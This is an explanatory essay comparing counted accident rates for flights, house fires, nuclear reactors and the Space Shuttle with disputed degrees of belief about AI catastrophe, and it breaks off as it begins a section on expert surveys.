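# Measured accident rates and disputed probabilities of AI catastrophe

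## How is the chance of a plane crash or a house fire known, and how is a degree of belief different?

A probability of disaster can be based on a count or on a judgement. Airlines and fire services record how many accidents occurred among how many flights or homes. Dividing the number of accidents by the number of flights or homes gives a *frequency*, which is how often an event occurred among a counted number of comparable cases. Where no such record exists, a person can still weigh what they know about a claim and state how strongly they believe it as a number between 0 and 1, which philosophers call a *credence*.

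The risk to airline passengers is measured by counting accidents. A researcher's 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a credence, or degree of belief. An AI catastrophe is a very large harm caused by AI. Some surveys define it as the death of a tenth of humanity, others as extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to the Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong*, and other informed people give figures near 0 or near 100%.

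People often compare the probability of AI catastrophe to an accident rate by asking who would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Does the comparison mislead by making a disputed judgement seem as reliable as an accident statistic? What should a prudent person or government do when experts dispute the probability itself? The answers depend on what each kind of number means and how people arrive at it.

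### Making a rate

The method was in use by 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt concluded from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they turned six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025 (IATA, 2026). That is 1.32 accidents per million flights, or about one per 760,000 flights. The most common were tail strikes, landing gear trouble, planes running off the runway and damage on the ground. Eight of the 51 accidents were fatal, or one per 4.8 million flights.

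A figure like 1.32 accidents per million flights is uncertain because the yearly count varies by chance, even if every flight carries the same small risk and accidents are independent of one another. For *k* independent events, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is about √*k*, and the count falls within 2√*k* of its long-run average roughly 95% of the time. For 51 accidents, 2√51 is about 14, so the data are consistent with a long-run average of 37 to 65 accidents a year, or 0.95 to 1.7 per million flights.

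As a share of the count, the margin is 2/√*k*, which is 20% for a hundred events and 2% for ten thousand, so rates for rare events are less certain. The eight fatal accidents have a margin of nearly six either way, which gives a rate between one in 3 million flights and one in 16 million. (The rule is crude for so few events; an exact calculation gives a range of about 3.5 to 16 accidents.) Pooling more years narrows the range. IATA's rate for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, is based on about 31 accidents, and its range is between one in 4 million and one in 9 million.

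In July 2026, the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, published a count for 2025 that differs from IATA's. It recorded 85 accidents, 4 of them fatal, on 38 million flights, or 2.2 accidents per million flights. Both counts could be correct, because even a measured accident rate depends on what people decide to count. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes others, such as repositioning flights and humanitarian charters. IATA also sets a damage threshold of repairs costing more than $1 million or a tenth of the hull's reserve value, whichever is lower.

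By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025. ICAO calls the drop a significant achievement, but it may be luck. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would split 14 accidents at least that unevenly between two years about one time in six. By IATA's count, fatal accidents rose from seven to eight over the same two years.

The square-root rule also requires independent events, and deaths in the same air crash are not independent. ICAO recorded 387 deaths in 2025, or 78 per billion passengers, about one in 13 million. Of those people, 260 died in a single accident, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June. (Flight Safety Foundation notes that 19 of them were on the ground, so the per-passenger figure is slightly too high.) Without that crash, the year's death rate would have been a third of what it was. The margin should therefore be calculated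 from the year's four fatal accidents, which makes it about as large as the rate itself. Applying the rule to the 387 deaths would give a margin of only 10%.

House fires are more common than plane crashes, which makes their rate easier to estimate precisely. Fire services in England attended 26,180 fires in homes in the year to March 2026, according to *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), a yearly bulletin from the housing ministry, MHCLG. England had 25.83 million homes in March 2025, according to the ministry's *Dwelling stock estimates, England* (2026). Dividing fires by homes gives 1.01 fires per thousand homes a year, or one for every 987 homes, with a margin of error of just over 1%.

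Chance is a minor source of error in the fire rate. Some 754,000 homes, 2.9% of the total, are vacant, and leaving them out of the calculation would change the rate by more than chance does. The count also omits fires that people put out themselves without calling anyone. The margin of error is 15% for the 184 deaths in recorded fires, about one for every 140,000 homes.

### One traveller, several rates

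An accident rate describes a group of flights, but a passenger wants to know the risk of tomorrow's flight. To apply the rate to that flight, someone has to decide which past flights are comparable. That set of past flights is called the *reference class*, and there is no rule for choosing the right one.

Take a traveller about to board a turboprop (a propeller plane with a turbine engine) run by an African airline that belongs to IATA. The flight falls into every one of these groups, with rates from IATA's release:

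| Flights counted as comparable | Accidents per million flights, 2025 | Average, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All airlines, worldwide | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| IATA member airlines, worldwide | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| All turboprops, worldwide | 4.08 | 3.70 |
| Airlines registered in Africa | 7.86 | 9.37 |
| Turboprops of airlines registered in Africa | 14.96 | 14.40 |

The answers differ by a factor of about twenty, and each is a correct rate for a group that includes this flight. Narrowing the group to flights more like this one leaves less data from which to calculate a rate. African airlines had seven accidents in 2025, five of them on turboprops. Among turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and several other former Soviet republics), the rate rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025 because of four accidents in about 60,000 flights.

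Narrowing the data to a single airline is even less informative. At the worldwide rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about once in 28 years, so a decade without one is likely whether the airline is a little safer or a little more dangerous than average. INFORMS's *Head to Head, No Proof Major Airlines Are Safer* (1999) compares established carriers with the jet airlines founded after the United States deregulated air travel. The newer airlines flew 3 million flights between 1987 and 1996 and had one fatal crash, the ValuJet disaster of 1996. That crash helped put several of them out of business, yet their record did not differ significantly from that of the established carriers. (Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor who made the comparison, disclosed that a law firm had hired him to defend ValuJet.) *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, by the economist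 Ian Savage, reports that statisticians usually can't distinguish the safety records of airlines of the same region and type. There is therefore little point in narrowing the data beyond region and type of airline.

The measured risk also depends on the years chosen. In later work, which MIT News described in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Barnett and Jan Reig Torra counted deaths per boarding passenger. The risk fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, halving about every ten years. A longer record includes more accidents to count, but the further back it goes, the less its flights resemble future ones.

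Accident rates depend on the class of flights chosen, but people can still rely on them, mainly because the differences rarely change what they should do. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In the two safer groups, the death risk per boarding was about one in 80 million. The third group's rate was 36.5 times that of the top group, or roughly one in 2.2 million. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for some 6,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. No defensible choice of class makes flying so dangerous that a sensible traveller would refuse it for fear of an accident. A factor of two does matter to an insurer, but an insurer covers thousands of flights and finds out within a few years if its prices are wrong.

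The measured risk from fire also depends on the group and the period chosen. In the year to March 2026, fires of all kinds in England killed 14.7 people per million among those aged 80 and over, against 0.9 per million among children aged 6 to 10. High-rise flats had 2.9 deaths per thousand fires in the latest year, well below the 7.8 for houses, but their ten-year average is higher because it includes the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

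In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how well past events serve as a reference class for them. A coin toss is at one end. Car accidents come next, where an insurer's estimate might change by 20% or so depending on which past data it uses. Political events, such as a country leaving the eurozone, are much further along, and human extinction through AI is further still. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

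The difference between estimating the chance of a plane crash and estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe seems to be one of degree. But every reference class a traveller could use leads to the same decision, while those available for AI could easily lead to opposite decisions.

### What a credence is

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies does not avoid this problem. He divides the problem into two parts. In his view, the first is resolved once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. A flight has one chance of an accident given that it is on an African turboprop and another given that its airline belongs to IATA, and there is no further fact about which is its real chance. The second part is which of these probabilities should guide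 a person's expectations, and Hájek concedes that this question remains.

A passenger who applies the figure of one in 80 million to tomorrow's flight therefore goes beyond the record of past flights, because tomorrow's flight will happen only once. The figure is now a credence, or degree of belief, based on a frequency.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used betting to define credences exactly. A person's credence in a claim is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. Someone whose price is 10p has a credence of 10%, which means they think odds of 9 to 1 against are fair.

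A bet is a poor way to define a degree of belief in human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Without a bet, a credence of 10% can be defined as being exactly as confident of the claim as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of which are red.

Such prices must obey the laws of probability. A credence must lie between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. These laws matter because anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ann gives 10% to an AI catastrophe this century and 80% to there being none. She will sell tickets that pay £1 on each outcome, for 10p and 80p. One of the tickets must pay out, so she takes in 90p and owes £1. If her credences added up to 110%, a bookmaker would sell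 her both tickets for £1.10, and she would collect £1.

The laws also tie credences to one another. The credence that two things both happen must equal the credence in one multiplied by the credence in the other given the first. If Ann gives 50% to somebody building superintelligent AI this century, and 20% to a catastrophe if they do, she must give at least 10% to an AI catastrophe. She can't give 3% because it sounds more moderate unless she also lowers at least one of the other two numbers.

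Coherence is an easy test to pass. As Cosmos Institute points out, a credence of 95% in AI catastrophe and a credence of 50% are both coherent, so long as each person's other beliefs fit. Judging whether someone's numbers are any good requires *calibration*, which is agreement between stated confidence and results. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 17% of the claims to which she gave 17% came true. The square-root reasoning applies here too. Out of 300 such claims, we would expect 51 to come true, and anything from 38 to 64 would be no evidence against her.

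Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts rather than a single one. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts will be of little help to a person deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Cosmos Institute thinks a degree of belief about a single event means very little. Someone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe can point to the other 70% if none comes, and to the 30% if one does. On this view, a number that no outcome could refute cannot be wrong about the world, so it carries no information about it.

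The same is true of every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single event, including tomorrow's rain and the passenger's one in 80 million. Unlike a figure for AI catastrophe, those two are backed by a record of many similar forecasts that have already been checked. The lack of such a record is a serious weakness in the evidence for the AI figure, but the figure's meaning depends on what its holder is committed to doing. A patient whose surgeon tells her that an operation has a 10% chance of killing her will have it only once, but she still learns something she would act on. Someone with a credence of 10% in a disaster should be willing to pay for precautions that would be absurd at one in a million, and should revise the number by a definite amount when evidence of a given strength arrives; someone who does neither doesn't hold that credence.

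That "definite amount" also explains how two people can disagree without either making a mistake. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds on a claim by a fixed factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If Ann starts at 1% and Ben at 50%, and both learn something four times as likely if the claim is true, Ann's odds go from 1:99 to 4:99, or 3.9%, and Ben's go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Both calculated correctly, but they started with different probabilities, and the laws of probability do not determine where a person starts.

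With enough data, people who start with very different estimates end up with nearly the same one. Suppose Ann guesses that one home in 100 has a fire each year, and holds that guess as firmly as if she had seen 10 fires among 1,000 homes. Ben guesses one in 10,000, as if he had seen one fire among 10,000 homes. If each adds a year of English records to these imagined cases, Ann's estimate becomes 1.0139 fires per thousand homes and Ben's becomes 1.0132. Their first estimates differed by a factor of 100, but their new ones are almost identical. There is no comparable set of cases for AI catastrophe, so two people who start with different estimates can continue to disagree.

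### Chance variation and ignorance

Suppose everyone knew that the true rate of fatal air accidents was exactly one per 5.6 million flights. At 2025's traffic, that would mean about seven a year on average, but some years would have three and others eleven, and nobody could predict which flights would have them. This is *chance variation*, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the rate exactly. In fact, from five years of flights, we know only that the rate is somewhere between one in 4 million and one in 9 million, and more flights would narrow the range. This is *uncertainty from ignorance*, which concerns the rate or the mechanism itself and which more knowledge could remove. Engineers call the first kind aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

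In 1921, the economist Frank Knight made a related distinction between "risk", where one can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and "uncertainty", where people understand a situation too poorly to put a number on it. Bayesians reply that a person can always state a degree of belief as a number. That is true, but the number alone doesn't show which of the two it describes.

Suppose a factory has two presses. One is old and worn, with a 10% chance of breaking down at random on each use. The other is new and comes from a production line where one press in ten has a flaw that makes it break down every time, while the rest never do. Before either press is used, the right credence in a breakdown on the first use is 10% for both. The chance of at least one breakdown over ten uses is 65% for the worn press (1 − 0.9¹⁰) but still 10% for the new one. After one successful use, the chance of a breakdown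 on the next use is still 10% for the worn press but zero for the new one. An inspector who knew what to look for could tell whether the new press was flawed before anyone switched it on, but no inspection could reveal on which use the worn press will fail.

Most of the uncertainty in a 10% credence about AI catastrophe is ignorance. Nobody knows whether people will build superintelligent AI or whether they could keep control of it, and neither question is decided by a new random draw each year. Still, someone who says 10% may suspect that the methods for controlling AI have a flaw that would show as soon as the systems were powerful enough, or may think that each new generation of systems brings its own small chance of disaster. On the second view, ten years without a catastrophe would be mostly luck, and the total risk would grow with each generation.

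## How do engineers estimate accidents that are too rare or too new to count?

Engineers often have to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. A new type of aircraft has no accident record when it first carries passengers, and most nuclear power stations run for decades without a meltdown. There is no frequency to measure, so the engineers' estimate is partly a credence, like a researcher's estimate for AI catastrophe. Engineers usually have more evidence than those researchers, including test results, the records of similar machines, and some knowledge of how the parts fail. For a few machines, the accident record later grew long enough to compare with the estimate.

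### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has run *n* times without failing. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make that record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

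The rule of three gives an upper limit, but someone deciding whether to switch the machine on may want a single probability that the next run will fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a formula for this in the 18th century, called the *rule of succession*. After *s* failures in *n* runs, the chance that the next run fails is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Laplace assumed that before the first run, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is like dropping a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and taking its position as *p*. Each run is another random point, and the machine fails if that point lands to the left of the first one. After *n* runs without a failure, the first point is the leftmost of *n* + 1, so the next run fails only if its point lands to the left of all the others. Each of the *n* + 2 points is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance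 that the next run fails is 1/(*n* + 2).

After 300 runs without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a one in 302 chance that the next run will fail. Before any runs, it gives one half, which is absurd for an airliner's first flight because Laplace's starting assumption ignores the good deal that engineers already know about the aircraft. The rule of three doesn't require a starting assumption, but its upper limit of 1% after the same 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of one in a billion.

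### One in a billion

Aircraft designers aim for risks far too small to confirm with an accident-free record. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the probability of a system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

The target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from British regulators who were writing rules for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them. The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The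 FAA says it is not a goal or a forecast for the accident rate.

Confirming a rate of one failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. A single aircraft would need more than 340,000 years of nonstop flight. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

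Engineers calculate the risk of such accidents from parts they can test, often with a *fault tree*. They put the accident at the top and work down through everything that could cause it. They add the probabilities when any one of several causes would be enough (which is accurate when the probabilities are small), and multiply them when several things must go wrong together. The tree ends in parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates.

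Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, any one of which is enough to steer it, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. A few thousand hours of testing on each system therefore seem to establish a failure rate that would take 3 billion hours of flying to confirm.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1989, an engine burst on a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa, and its fragments cut all three sets of pipes. If that happened once in 10 million hours, the risk would be about one in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the calculated figure. The FAA does not accept a calculated one in a billion as sufficient proof. It asks manufacturers to study separately the events that could cause several failures at once, including fires, bird strikes, burst engines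 and maintenance errors.

Nuclear engineers applied fault trees on a much larger scale. In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT published the Reactor Safety Study for the American nuclear regulator. The team used the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to calculate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated the margins of error. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The regulator stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable in January 1979, and two months later part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

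The world's power reactors have since accumulated roughly 20,000 years of operation, so Rasmussen's figure implies about one meltdown. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with five melted cores between them. If the expected number of accidents were one, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet type that Rasmussen's team had not studied. The estimate was probably too low, by a factor of around two to five. Three of the five cores melted at Fukushima because the same tsunami knocked out the power supply to all of them, so a calculation that treated the three as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three melting.

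The study was also useful apart from its estimate of the total risk. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Later, at Three Mile Island, the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening.

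### Software

Engineers can estimate how often valves wear out by testing a thousand of them. A program's faults don't change with use, and it fails when an input triggers one of them. Because the inputs vary, engineers can still give the program a failure rate, but they can't estimate it by counting worn parts.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's. A program that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

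They then considered whether programmers could extrapolate from the faults they find and fix. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third fault.

The remaining option was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use whichever output at least two versions agreed on, just as three hydraulic systems back one another up. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 90 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. John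 Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would, probably because programmers find the same things difficult. No feasible experiment could show that failures are independent at rates of one in a billion, because joint failures that rare would not appear during the test.

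Other specialists are a little more hopeful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". The testing time needed depends partly on how often the program receives inputs in use. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers can run it ten times a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot speed through years of its use in the same way.

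For complex systems, regulators therefore rely largely on how carefully people wrote and checked the design. Airline passengers accept this approach every day, and a long record of aircraft built this way, with known accident rates, supports it.

### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its two booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

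The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which was too few flights to settle the matter. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in eight for the chance of a loss per flight, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of one in 26 for the next flight.

The record of earlier flights also supported the engineers' figure. A safety officer reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or one in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman considered one in 50 a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. He thought exceptional care might bring the risk below one in 100, but one in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The Shuttle carried two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

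NASA objected mainly to the comparison with those rockets, which had carried no people. Officials maintained that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

For the Shuttle's main engines, Feynman had data from about 250,000 seconds of operation, with about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies one failure per 500 missions for each engine. The engineers also disagreed widely about the chance of an engine failure. Those at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

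Gas had eroded the O-rings on some earlier flights, which was also a warning. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was as deep as its full radius. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that nobody understood.

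The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two orbiters were lost, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000. The record is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 50, but easily long enough to rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

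### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA completed an analysis of the remaining risk on 3 December. The FAA estimated that if the software wasn't fixed, the fleet would suffer 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over its lifetime.

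The forecast depended on the analysts' guess that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* calls this a gross overestimate, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. A crash requires both a misfire and a pilot who fails to correct it, so the forecast is proportional to the assumed share of pilots who fail. If the analysts had assumed that one in ten pilots would fail, instead of one in 100, the forecast would have been ten times higher, at 154 crashes.

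Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, faced the same problem in a different case. He asked several of the agency's pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. The method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative", he said in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. According to the FAA's guidance on aircraft design, numerical probabilities of crew error are not currently feasible.

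Despite the forecast of 15 crashes, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019. It had already reminded pilots how to handle the fault. On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed from the same cause, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

The forecast covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, or one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 had about a 1% chance of a crash in those 97 days, even if all of them had flown throughout. The crash could have been bad luck, but it is much easier to explain if far more than one pilot in 100 would have failed. After the crashes, Congress ordered a review of the method. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), recommended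 that the FAA account for uncertainty in its inputs and suggested the nuclear regulator's form of risk analysis as a model.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

NASA's managers and the FAA's analysts both gave a probability that held only if their reasoning was sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the point as a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

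P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*, and it is the only one of these terms that a risk report provides.

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

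One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that the report has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. American physicists made a serious mistake in predicting the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

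Physicists who assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth produced some of the smallest risk estimates on record. One team used an argument of about 30 steps to put the danger from a hypothetical form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of a collider's operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. It did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although no observers could exist on a planet that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion.

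According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, those chances multiply to 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Under those assumptions, the original figure is a negligible part of the total risk.

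One objection is that doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt raises the estimate. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail. The weakest point is P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument is wrong, which nobody knows how to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong. That probability is a credence, even when the rest of the calculation comes from measured rates.

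For estimates near 10%, Ord and colleagues consider the correction for a possibly unsound argument negligible, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That is right if the argument is almost certainly sound, but few people would say that of any argument about AI catastrophe. If an argument that leads to an estimate of 10% has an even chance of being unsound, the overall risk is the average of 10% and the risk if the argument is unsound. That average is 5.5% if the second figure is 1%, and 20% if it is 30%.

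### Asteroids

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion for the yearly chance of an asteroid impact that threatens humanity, although nobody has ever recorded one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats asteroids as an exception among extinction threats. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to large impacts and calculate how much energy it would take to cause a global catastrophe. Small and large asteroids obey the same laws of motion, and astronomers can also search the sky for the large ones.

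A long record of small events is not enough to estimate the chance of much larger ones without understanding the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies the same method to terrorism. In a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, the chance of a given death toll fell along a neat curve as the toll rose. Extended to the whole human population, the curve gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this result seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the number of deaths, and the extension covers seven more. The exponent that sets the curve's slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

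Physics alone isn't enough to estimate even the risk from asteroids. The risk also depends on whether people could deflect a large asteroid in time. That depends on technology and politics, and titotal sees no reliable way to estimate it. An AI catastrophe would depend on technology and politics at every stage.

### How far does the Shuttle resemble AI?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* launch. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had predicted a catastrophic seal failure. The night before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they spent hours arguing for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

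Price expects critics to reply that the engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. He calls this difference "one of degree", because nobody had run large statistical trials of the Shuttle either, and people who manage risks routinely work with rough figures based on expert judgement. He concedes other differences. Boisjoly's team had designed the part whose failure they predicted, and the Shuttle was about to launch, whereas AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks was not imminent. NASA had procedures for hearing such warnings, although they failed, and AI had no comparable institution. The Shuttle decision put seven lives at risk, while the AI case concerns some eight billion.

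Price is right that the difference is one of degree, but he understates it. The engineers knew how 2,900 earlier rockets had fared and how the Shuttle's engines had behaved over 250,000 seconds of running. They had examined damaged seals from earlier flights and could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause the failure. People who estimate the risk from superintelligent AI have no earlier examples of it to count and no agreed account of how it would fail. Misbehaviour in today's AI systems may be a warning like the damaged seals, but nobody knows how to calculate from it what a far more capable system would do.

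The engineers' evidence ruled out some failure rates, though their disagreement over the main engines shows that it did not give them a precise one. At the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, those 2,900 rocket flights should have produced no failures, but they produced 121. Anyone who took the record seriously would have put the risk from a single booster between 1 in 25 and 1 in 1,000, a 40-fold range. No comparable record rules out either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2 as the chance of an AI catastrophe.

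## How far apart are the estimates of AI catastrophe?

In surveys from the first half of 2026, the typical answer from AI experts and specialists in catastrophic risk ranged from 2% to 25%, and individual answers covered nearly the whole scale. Some of that spread comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement. One group estimated the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, while another estimated the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, whatever the cause.

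### The surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute surveys the panel every month, along with members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a tested record of accurate short-range forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

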